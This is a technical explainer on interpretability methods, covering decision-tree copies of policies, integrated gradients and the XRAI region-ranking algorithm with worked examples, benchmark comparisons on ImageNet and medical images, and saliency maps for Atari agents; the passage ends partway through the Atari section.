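The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, but returns varied so much that chance may explain part of the difference. For two simulated walking and running robots, even the unpruned trees got only about half the return of the networks they were copied from. In those cases, a readable tree would explain a much worse policy than the network's. The paper measures readability only by the number of leaves and doesn't test whether people understand the trees.

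Al-Tamari and Kadour made their tree smaller by adding a feature called "pole urgency", the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity. (SILVER's rule above contains the same combination, with a constant of 1.) Without this feature, the tree would need many small steps to approximate a diagonal boundary between angle and angular velocity, because it tests one feature at a time. They also added noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-failures.

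The tree, seven levels deep, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did. However, the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, while the network pushed smoothly. The switching could cause severe wear on a real machine, but the return doesn't reflect this. The paper also reports that the pole swung by about 0.5 radians to either side, which contradicts its stated failure limit of 0.2095 radians.

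The new urgency feature complicates TreeSHAP because the interventional version may combine the urgency from one state with the angle from another, although urgency is calculated from the angle. It would make more sense to treat only the four original features as players and recalculate urgency for every mixture. A test of urgency would then involve two players, which the standard algorithm doesn't allow, but four features have only 16 coalitions, so the Shapley values can be computed by enumerating them all.

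When a tree is too large to read in full, a reader can follow just the path that leads to a particular action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copied policies into trees with DAgger and had a language model turn such paths into ordinary sentences. In one test, agents in a simulated rescue mission explored first and cleared rubble later. The explanations identified this strategy in 18 of 20 states where the agent was pursuing a long-term goal, compared with 4 of 20 when the language model wasn't given the path. But when the tree is a copy, a path has the same weakness as TreeSHAP. In the braking example, the path would include the light but not the gap.

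This problem doesn't arise if the tree is the policy. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a small grid containing lava, with the goal always in the same corner. The tree reached the goal every time, but the tests in its nodes showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava to check this, the agent got stuck. A new tree trained with random positions included a test for the goal and solved the changed grids.

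## XRAI step by step on a picture of a cat and a dog

A tree that tests one feature at a time is readable when the features are a few named quantities, such as the position of a goal. It is much less useful when the features are the roughly 50,000 pixels of a small photograph, because a single pixel means little by itself. XRAI therefore ranks regions of an image. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, the name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals". The method starts with an attribution for every pixel, normally from integrated gradients.

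### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter. It takes little compute but can miss a pixel's contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. A classifier whose predicted probability is already close to 1 can behave the same way.

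Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the baseline is a black image, increasing $\alpha$ gradually brightens the whole picture. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

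Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change, $f(x)-f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near 0, so that the attributions sum to about $f(x)$.

### The Aumann-Shapley value

Economists already had this formula for dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. It comes from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) describes the Aumann-Shapley value as an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible contribution. If $I$ stands for all the players and $ds$ for one tiny player, its value is

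$$\int_0^1\bigl[v(tI+ds)-v(tI)\bigr]\,dt.$$

The integral form of TreeSHAP used players who arrive at random times between 0 and 1, and the same idea explains this formula. With only a few players, the coalition at time $t$ depends on chance, but with infinitely many, it always contains a fraction $t$ of each kind. Integrated gradients treat the brightness of each pixel as infinitely many such players, so at $t=0.3$ every pixel has 30% of its brightness. The ordinary Shapley value would instead use images with about 30% of the pixels at full brightness and the rest black.

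Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for some functions. For $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both give each feature 1/2. They disagree for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with the same baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

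Sundararajan and Najmi's practical argument for integrated gradients is that they are faster to compute than Shapley values. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, while integrated gradients take 20 to 300. But integrated gradients require a model with useful gradients, so Sundararajan and Najmi rule them out for tree ensembles, whose output is constant except for jumps at the split thresholds.

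The straight line is only one possible path from the baseline to the input, and every path gives a different attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and nullity while depending solely on the function the network computes. They also argued that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about costs, which never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. The paper repairs the claim by also requiring that no attribution be negative when the output never falls as the inputs move towards their final values. It also cites work showing that other simple path methods satisfy all the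 original requirements, so those requirements don't single out the straight line.

### Approximating the integral

In practice, a program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and takes the average. If the last point is the input, twenty points give each feature of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) an attribution of 0.525 instead of 0.5. The attributions then sum to 1.05 instead of 1, and with 100 points they sum to 1.01. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap in completeness equals the numerical error of the integral.

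Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise using more if the attributions don't add up to the change in the model's score. Google's software chooses the points by Gaussian quadrature, which the fastest versions of TreeSHAP also use. For XRAI, Google Cloud suggests starting with 50 steps and allows up to 100.

### Black pixels and the white baseline

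The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ in the formula is 0 for any pixel equal to the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no attribution, however much the network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show a black beetle whose dark centre gets no attribution, while bright pixels in the background get some. The problem is more serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for pictures of skin cancer because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion itself would get zero attribution.

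XRAI computes integrated gradients twice, with a black and a white baseline, and combines the results. Each calculation multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness minus the baseline's. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.1 has a factor of only 0.1 in the first calculation, but −0.9 in the second. If making the pixel brighter would lower the output, its gradient is negative, and the second calculation gives it a positive attribution, which is the right sign for a dark pixel that helps the network recognise a beetle.

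Every pixel can receive credit because all pixels have the same total distance from black and white, but the attributions still depend on the gradients along the two lines. The average of the two results sums to the output for the picture minus the average output for the black and white images. Kapishnikov and colleagues also considered random baselines, but these produce a different map on every run and can add spurious patterns.

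### Why single pixels are unreliable

Even with a suitable baseline, integrated gradients can give zero to a pixel that the output depends on. Kapishnikov and colleagues showed this with two-pixel images, where each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. They drew random outputs between 0 and 0.5 on a 20 by 20 grid, set the output to 1 at (127, 127), and joined the points with a smooth surface. At the peak, a small change in either pixel makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally. The plain gradient is 0 there, so it gives neither pixel any credit. Integrated gradients gave one of the pixels zero for some of the random surfaces.

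This happens because the surface far from the peak also affects the result. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, and the climb to the peak adds 0.5 to each pixel's attribution. Earlier on the line, the output rises with the second pixel and falls equally fast with the first. Both pixels get brighter together, so these effects cancel and the output stays the same. But integrated gradients might still add 0.5 to the second pixel's attribution and subtract 0.5 from the first's. The final attributions are then 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second.

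Their sum is still 1, because by completeness it depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the line. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that the sum is always 1.0, but this requires an output of 0 at the baseline. If the baseline output is 0.5, the sum is 0.5. They concluded that sums over regions are more reliable than single pixels. But summing removes the errors only if they cancel within the region, so it doesn't help with the sideways slope if the two pixels are in different regions.

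### The algorithm

XRAI ranks the regions in five steps:

1. Compute an attribution $A_i$ for every pixel, using integrated gradients with black and white baselines.
2. Divide the image into segments six times, with scale settings of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200.
3. Drop all segments smaller than 20 pixels and extend the others by 5 pixels on every side.
4. Start with an empty mask $M$, the set of pixels chosen so far. For each remaining segment $s$, calculate the average attribution of the pixels it would add:

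$$g_s=\frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i.$$

5. Add the segment with the highest $g_s$ to the mask, record it, and repeat step 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

The segmentation algorithm, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004, starts with single pixels and merges neighbouring regions of similar colour. It merges two regions if the colour difference across their border is no greater than each region's limit, which is the variation within the region plus the scale divided by the region's size. Suppose two regions each have 20 pixels and an internal variation of 10, and the difference across their border is 14. At a scale of 50, the limit is 10 + 50/20 = 12.5, so they stay separate. At a scale of 100, it is 15, so they merge. Higher scales produce larger segments, but sizes also vary greatly with local contrast, according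 to the documentation of skimage, the Python library that XRAI uses for this step.

Kapishnikov and colleagues segment the image at six scales so that the result doesn't depend on one setting. Each scale divides up the whole image, so segments from different scales overlap, and their total area is about six times that of the image. A cat's eye may be a segment at one scale and part of a whole-head segment at another.

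XRAI extends the segments because their borders usually follow edges, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. The extension also makes small segments less precise. A 10 by 10 pixel square grows to about four times its area, and the added pixels belong to neighbouring segments.

### The cat and the dog

A picture of a cat and a dog shows why the sign of a region's sum matters. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, the network's probability for "cat" is near 0 when the picture is empty, rises to 1.0 when the cat appears and falls to 0.6 when the dog is added. The dog lowers it because the class probabilities must sum to 1 and some of the total now goes to "dog". Plain gradients highlight both animals, since changing either one changes the probability for "cat". Integrated gradients had a positive sum over the box around the cat and a negative sum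 over the one around the dog.

Kapishnikov and colleagues explain these signs by completeness, with a change of 1.0 for the cat and −0.4 for the dog. But completeness only requires the attributions to sum to 0.6. If the dog appeared first, the probability of "cat" would already be near 0 and could hardly fall, so the dog would add about 0 and the cat 0.6. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 0.8 for the cat region and −0.2 for the dog region. Integrated gradients may split the total differently, depending on the gradients along the line.

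For a worked example, suppose that the pixel attributions do add up to 1.0 for the cat and −0.4 for the dog, in an invented image of 100 pixels. The cat covers 20 pixels, including a face of 4 pixels with a total of 0.4. The dog covers 10 pixels, and the remaining 70 are background with a total of 0. The image is too small for the 20-pixel minimum, which would remove the face, and for the 5-pixel extension, so the example leaves out both. XRAI then chooses the segments in this order:

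| Step | Segment | New pixels | Sum of attributions | Average per new pixel | Area covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 2 | Rest of the cat | 16 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | 20% |
| 3 | Background | 70 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | Dog | 10 | −0.4 | −0.04 | 100% |

XRAI adds the face first, even though the rest of the cat has a larger sum, because it compares averages. If a coarser scale also supplies the whole cat as one segment, XRAI still adds the face first, since the whole cat's average is only 1.0/20 = 0.05. In the second round the face is already in the mask, so the whole cat would add the same 16 pixels as the rest of the cat, with the same average of 0.0375.

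According to a footnote in the XRAI paper, the published results used a different rule, which averages over the whole mask including the new segment, and the rule in step 4 can produce better results. In this example, the two rules agree on the face and the rest of the cat, but then differ. Under the whole-mask rule, adding the background would give an average of 1.0/90 = 0.011, while adding the dog would give 0.6/30 = 0.02. Because the dog is smaller, it would come before the background even though it lowers the output. If the background consisted of seven segments of 10 pixels each, the dog would come last under both rules.

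### A ranking of areas

XRAI ranks the areas of an image, and users usually view the ranking as a heatmap or show only the top few per cent of the image. In one of Kapishnikov and colleagues' examples, a picture of two goldfinches, the top 3% contains one bird and the top 10% contains both. In the invented image, the top 20% is exactly the cat.

The ranking doesn't show how much of the output each area accounts for. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would leave the ranking unchanged, and some area always comes first even if none matters much. The ranking also doesn't distinguish areas that have no effect from areas that count against the class. Someone who looks only at the top 20% can't tell that the dog lowered the probability of "cat" by more than the background did. To see that, they also need the sum of the attributions in each area.

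XRAI segments the image by colour, without using the network. Suppose the dog's fur is the same colour as the cat's, and the segmentation merges the dog with the cat's body at every scale. Once the face has been added, this merged segment adds 26 pixels whose attributions sum to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, an average of about 0.008. It ranks second, ahead of the background, so the dog now appears to support "cat", even though the pixel attributions are the same as before.

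*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) raises the same concern, that such segments may not match what the model has learned. *XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions* (2019) acknowledges that nothing in the algorithm makes it choose segments that people would find meaningful. XRAI also needs visible colour differences. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* advises against using it on low-contrast images such as X-rays and recommends integrated gradients instead.

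### Guided integrated gradients

XRAI can use any pixel attributions in step 1, so a better pixel method could improve its ranking. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the noise from sideways slopes. They found that the gradients at points along the straight line were often much larger than the change in the output, so most of the slope pointed away from the line.

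The Guided IG method chooses a path that depends on the network. At each step, it takes the pixels that haven't reached their final brightness and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards it. Pixels with large gradients change later, when their gradients may have fallen. The attributions still satisfy completeness, as they do for any path. But each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't process the steps for one image in parallel.

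The Guided IG paper measured the noise by following random closed paths that started and ended at the same image. Following a path in reverse gives attributions that cancel the original ones, so the average attribution over all closed paths is zero for every pixel. On 10,000 sampled paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 72% to 81% lower than that of ordinary integrated gradients, depending on the network.

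A less noisy map can still miss an important feature. For example, the function $x_1x_2+0.1x_2$ has an output of 1.1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Ordinary integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 0.5 to the first feature and 0.6 to the second. If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, it starts with the first, whose gradient is 0 while the second is 0. The output doesn't change until the second feature moves, so the second gets the whole 1.1, even though setting the first back to 0 would lower the output to 0.1.

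Anchors limit this effect by forcing the path to return to the straight line at set points. With one anchor halfway, the first feature in this example gets 0.25, and with more anchors its value approaches 0.5. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

"Guided Integrated Gradients: An Adaptive Path Method for Removing Noise" also tests Guided IG as the pixel map for XRAI, scoring how well the ranking separates the pixels of the labelled object from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On ImageNet photographs with one of the networks tested, replacing ordinary IG with Guided IG raised the score from 0.765 to 0.829 with a black baseline, and from 0.820 to 0.854 with black and white baselines. Adding the white baseline to ordinary IG therefore helped nearly as much as changing the path. On retinal images with a black baseline, Guided IG without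 anchors lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.630, while the version with 20 anchors raised it to 0.831. The score measures agreement with human markings, so it can't show whether the network relied on the same pixels.

### Later path methods

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the attributions over many baselines along the straight line from the original baseline to the image. The paper proves that this cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third when the baselines are spread evenly. However, it gives less weight to gradients near the original baseline. If the gradients are constant along the line, the attributions shrink by half while the typical noise falls only to about 58% of its previous level, so the noise is larger relative to the attributions. XRAI's ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the attributions, so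 it would gain nothing in that case.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which the picture appears. The method uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to separate the difference between the baseline and the image into layers. The first layers contain the broad light and dark areas, and the last contain fine texture and noise. The path adds the first layers early, so the network receives the rough shape of an object before its details.

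The main test adds pixels to an image in order of attribution, then removes them in the same order, and compares the network's confidence between the two. On ImageNet with a ResNet18 network, the spectral method scored 0.342, against 0.312 for a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for the straight line. The spectral method took about 16% longer than the straight line. On pictures of pets with the same type of network, the sharpening path did better than the spectral method, scoring 0.546 against 0.521.

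Kim and colleagues prove that their layers give the closest approximation to the picture for a given number of layers. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the attributions are faithful to the network. In a pilot test on text, the method came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when it added most of the layers at once, which suggests that the advantage of starting with broad shapes is specific to images.

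## How XRAI performed on ImageNet and in medical images

Agreement with human markings can't show what a network relied on, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested XRAI against the network's own output. They blurred each picture, restored its pixels starting with those XRAI ranked most important, and recorded how soon the network recognised the picture again.

### Performance information curves

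At each step of the test, the regions ranked highest so far are sharp and the rest of the image is blurred. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose blurring over blacking out because the hard edge around a cut-out region can itself change the network's output. They compressed each partly restored image and divided its file size by that of the original. The horizontal axis shows this ratio, which roughly measures how much information the image contains.

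On the accuracy curve, the vertical axis shows the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly at each file size. On the probability curve, it shows the median ratio of the class's probability in the partly restored picture to its probability in the original. For example, if the network gave "terrier" a probability of 0.8 in the original and 0.6 in the partly restored picture, the ratio is 0.75. A larger area under either curve means that the network needed less information to recognise the pictures.

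The closest competitor was Grad-CAM, which takes the grids of feature detectors in a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, often only 7 by 7 or 10 by 10 cells, and Grad-CAM then enlarges it to the size of the picture.

| Area under the curve | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
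|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI does best on three of the four measures and Grad-CAM on the other, but the two never differ by more than 0.017, and the paper gives no margins of error. XRAI beats integrated gradients by much more, 0.09 to 0.17. Both use the same kind of pixel attributions, so this gain comes from grouping the pixels into regions.

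It's less clear what this gain means. The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet on ResNet50 it gets a higher accuracy score than both plain gradients and integrated gradients with a black baseline. A map can therefore score fairly well just by restoring the parts of a picture that would help any classifier. A useful control, which the paper doesn't include, would have kept XRAI's segments but ranked them without the network, for instance by their distance from the centre of the picture.

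XRAI led more clearly at matching the outlines that people had drawn around objects. It scored 0.836 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients with both baselines. This is an advantage for someone who wants to find the object. But if a network recognises a husky partly by the snow behind it, a correct map should include some of the snow, which would lower its score on this measure.

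### A second round against Grad-CAM

Kapishnikov and colleagues repeated the probability test in 2021, in their paper on Guided IG, with more networks and a second collection of photographs called Open Images:

| Area under the probability curve | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
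| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Integrated gradients alone | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |

In this later test, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of the original XRAI on all three ImageNet networks, including Inception, where XRAI had led in 2019. The two methods are about level on ImageNet. On Open Images, XRAI was far ahead of Grad-CAM, and even integrated gradients alone beat Grad-CAM.

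The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is possibly because Open Images photographs often show several objects. In the 2019 examples, Grad-CAM tended to expand from one spot, and with two birds or two snails it sometimes highlighted the space between them. XRAI could pick out separate areas, such as both eyes and the snout of a spaniel.

### Whether the curves favour compact regions

Kapishnikov and colleagues used file size instead of area, arguing that an area axis would unfairly penalise methods that produce connected regions. Scattered pixels along the edges of a cat can make it recognisable, while the same number of pixels in one patch of fur may not. The researchers also noted that people find cluttered maps harder to read.

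But file size has the opposite bias. A 10 by 10 patch and 100 scattered pixels cover the same area, but the scattered pixels make a larger file because sharp dots on a blurred background compress badly. They therefore count as more information on the curve, although much of the extra is speckle that doesn't help the network. Using file size favors XRAI and Grad-CAM, which both produce connected regions, over integrated gradients.

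In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues provide evidence that how methods compare depends on the test. With a ResNet101 network, Grad-CAM's area under the probability curve was 76.9 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for integrated gradients. In a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how much of the class's probability remains, integrated gradients did slightly better than Grad-CAM, with 13.5 against 14.0 (lower is better).

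They found the same pattern in their own method, which combines gradients at the image with gradients at a late layer of the network. When they switched from the last layer, a 7 by 7 grid, to the one before it, a finer 14 by 14 grid, the deletion score improved from 12.8 to 10.3, but the area under the probability curve worsened from 78.1 to 72.3. The two layers also detect different things, so grid size may not explain the whole change. Barkan and colleagues didn't include XRAI in their tests, but its large lead over integrated gradients might shrink or disappear in a deletion test.

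In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) sorted 25 partly restored versions of each picture into 100 bins by relative file size. Few versions fell into the bins for small files, so the curve fluctuated widely there. They proposed replacing file size on the axis with a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, which spread the versions more evenly and gave a smoother curve.

The change also affected the comparison between methods. These are the areas under the probability curve for an InceptionV3 network:

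| Path used for integrated gradients | File size | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 0.087 | 0.211 |
| Guided IG | 0.061 | 0.215 |
| Gradual sharpening of a blurred picture | 0.171 | 0.214 |

The sharpening path appears about twice as good as the straight line when measured with file size, but the three are practically tied when measured with visual similarity. Yang and colleagues didn't test XRAI either, so its rank on the revised curve is unknown.

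Scores are comparable only within a single paper, because the networks and details such as the blur can differ between papers. Integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.530 on an Inception network in 2019 but only 0.087 here, although both papers describe the same basic test.

### Randomizing the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses everything it has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency methods for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. If a method produces nearly the same map for the random network, the map can't depend much on what the network learned.

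Kapishnikov and colleagues argued that XRAI passes because it works from integrated gradients, which depend on the network. They cited an analysis that found no correlation between integrated gradients for random and trained networks. They also showed integrated gradients maps, rather than XRAI maps, of handwritten digits for a network trained on the correct labels and one trained on random labels. Only the first network's map followed the digit.

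The argument shows only that XRAI depends on the network to some extent. XRAI segments the picture by colour, so using a random network changes the ranking of the segments but not their outlines, and the map can still have the shape of a dog or a lung.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, ran the check on XRAI itself in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used networks that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia in chest X-rays, and measured the similarity of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For each method, they took 50 random pairs of its maps of different X-rays from the trained network and averaged the similarity within each pair. A method passes if its maps of the same X-ray before and after randomizing the network are no more similar than that average.

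| Method | Pneumothorax, after randomizing | Limit | Pneumonia, after randomizing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |

XRAI failed on both diseases. Integrated gradients also failed on both, though by less, which undermines the premise of the original argument as well. None of the other six methods failed on both. Grad-CAM passed on both, but its margin for pneumothorax was only 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

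Arun and colleagues overstate their finding when they describe XRAI as invariant to the trained parameters. In their own results, its maps matched the diseased areas significantly better with the trained networks than with the random ones, so the weights influence which segments rank highest. The similarity measure compares whole maps, and the fixed segment outlines probably account for much of the resemblance between maps from trained and random networks. Comparing the order of the segments would separate the effect of the weights from that of the outlines. A user can't tell from a sensible-looking XRAI map that the network has learned anything.

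### Chest X-rays

The same study is the most thorough independent evaluation of XRAI. It used 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and set aside about a tenth of each for testing. The main networks classified well, scoring 0.889 and 0.936, where 0.5 is chance.

Arun and colleagues first measured how well each map located the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. This measure suits small targets because the many healthy pixels a map leaves out don't count toward its score.

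The maps were compared with two references. One was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows. The other was a network trained specifically to locate the disease.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average marked area | 0.142 | 0.465 |
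| Smoothed integrated gradients (the worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the best of the eight methods and the only one that was significantly better than the average marked area. These results therefore don't support Google Cloud's advice to prefer integrated gradients to XRAI for X-rays. But XRAI's results varied widely between patients. For pneumothorax, the standard deviation was 0.240, larger than the mean. Doctors who need to know where the disease is are better off using the network trained for that task.

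A map can score low and still show correctly what the classifier relied on. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube is a strong clue that a patient has a pneumothorax, since doctors insert one to treat it. If the classifier relies on the tube, a map that highlights it is correct as an explanation but gets a lower location score, because much of the tube may lie outside the marked area.

XRAI also had the most consistent maps of any method, both between two separately trained networks of the same design (similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia) and between two networks of different designs (0.487 and 0.754). The fixed segments raise these values too, because both networks' maps share the same outlines. For pneumothorax, the trained network's XRAI maps were more similar to those of its randomized version (0.814) than to those of a second trained network (0.643).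 Agreement between two XRAI maps is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same parts of an image.

### Other medical images

Grouping pixels into regions can be a disadvantage when the signs of a disease are small and scattered. On 165 retinal images from people screened for diabetic eye disease, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that XRAI matched the experts' markings less closely (0.793) than integrated gradients alone (0.833) or Grad-CAM (0.837). They suggest that sparser maps suit these images better.

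*Visual Interpretable and Explainable Deep Learning Models for Brain Tumor MRI* (2022) judged XRAI's maps the best of those it compared. With a DenseNet121 network, however, only 35% of XRAI's maps came close to experts' tumour outlines. The study also covered chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, but these had no expert outlines for comparison.

*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, shows XRAI and Grad-CAM heatmaps for five X-rays that the model correctly flagged as abnormal and five that it flagged by mistake. The two methods mostly highlighted similar regions, though they sometimes differed in how far the regions extended and how severe they appeared. Their agreement on the mistaken cases could help a developer find out what caused the errors, but ten examples are too few to show which method is more accurate.

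Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that seven saliency methods, not including XRAI, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. Such comparisons with people are rare. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of explanations for medical imaging, found only ten studies, or 8%, that had checked their explanations against human judgement.

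### Vision transformers

Nearly all of these tests used convolutional networks, which build up features of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches directly.

*Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025) applied XRAI to Swin-Tiny, a transformer that had been the best at recognising faults in thermal images of solar panels. The paper shows maps for each type of fault, but only for images that the network classified correctly. It uses the maps to interpret the network but doesn't test whether they are accurate.

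Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, testing 13 methods on eight networks. They left out XRAI but included integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative had the best scores for locating objects within a box on most networks, but did poorly on transformers that use a linear form of attention, which takes less computation. Most of their apparent advantage disappeared in a stricter test against the object's exact outline. The box test had inflated their scores because many maps, even vague ones, point inside a box that fills much of the picture.

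Swin transformers pose a problem for XRAI because they restrict much of the exchange between patches to small windows. Nishankar and colleagues found that this degrades gradient-based maps and can leave marks along the window borders. XRAI computes its pixel attributions from the same gradients, so an error that covers a whole segment would change that segment's rank.

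## Atari agents and other policies that act from images

Most experiments with saliency maps for agents use Atari 2600 video games, where the agent sees only the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 32 works that explain an agent's actions with saliency maps and 13 that use SHAP.

### Which number to explain

As with the traffic-signal agents, the difference between two actions' predicted returns can explain a choice better than either return alone. In deep Q-learning, these predicted returns are called Q-values. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost to the right, and the agent goes left:

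| | Q-value, left | Q-value, right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost on the screen | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Ghost painted out | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Contribution of the ghost | −2 | −13 | 11 |

The agent goes left because of the ghost, and would otherwise go right. The Q-value of going left could suggest the opposite, because the ghost lowers it by 2. But the ghost adds 11 to the difference between this Q-value and that of going right, which shows why the agent chose left. With more than two actions, it is natural to compare the chosen action with the runner-up. Another option is to explain the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the predicted return for the state.

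Other agents output action probabilities. A probability close to 1 may barely change when an important object disappears, so it can help to explain the unnormalised scores from which the network computes the probabilities. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) got sharper saliency maps this way in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

One frame of an Atari game doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so many agents receive the last four frames, usually shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, with the ball in a slightly different place in each frame. Painting the ball out of only the newest frame makes it seem to vanish. Painting it out of the three older frames removes the evidence of its motion but leaves its position. An explanation that adds up the attributions across the four frames can't separate the effect of the ball's position from that of its motion.

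### An agent that read the answers off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues explained agents that have both a policy and a value function. They blurred a small round patch of the newest frame, measured the change in the network's output, and repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down. The importance of a patch for the policy was

$$S=\tfrac12\sum_a (z_a-z'_a)^2,$$

where $z_a$ and $z'_a$ are the scores of action $a$ before and after blurring. A second map did the same for the predicted return.

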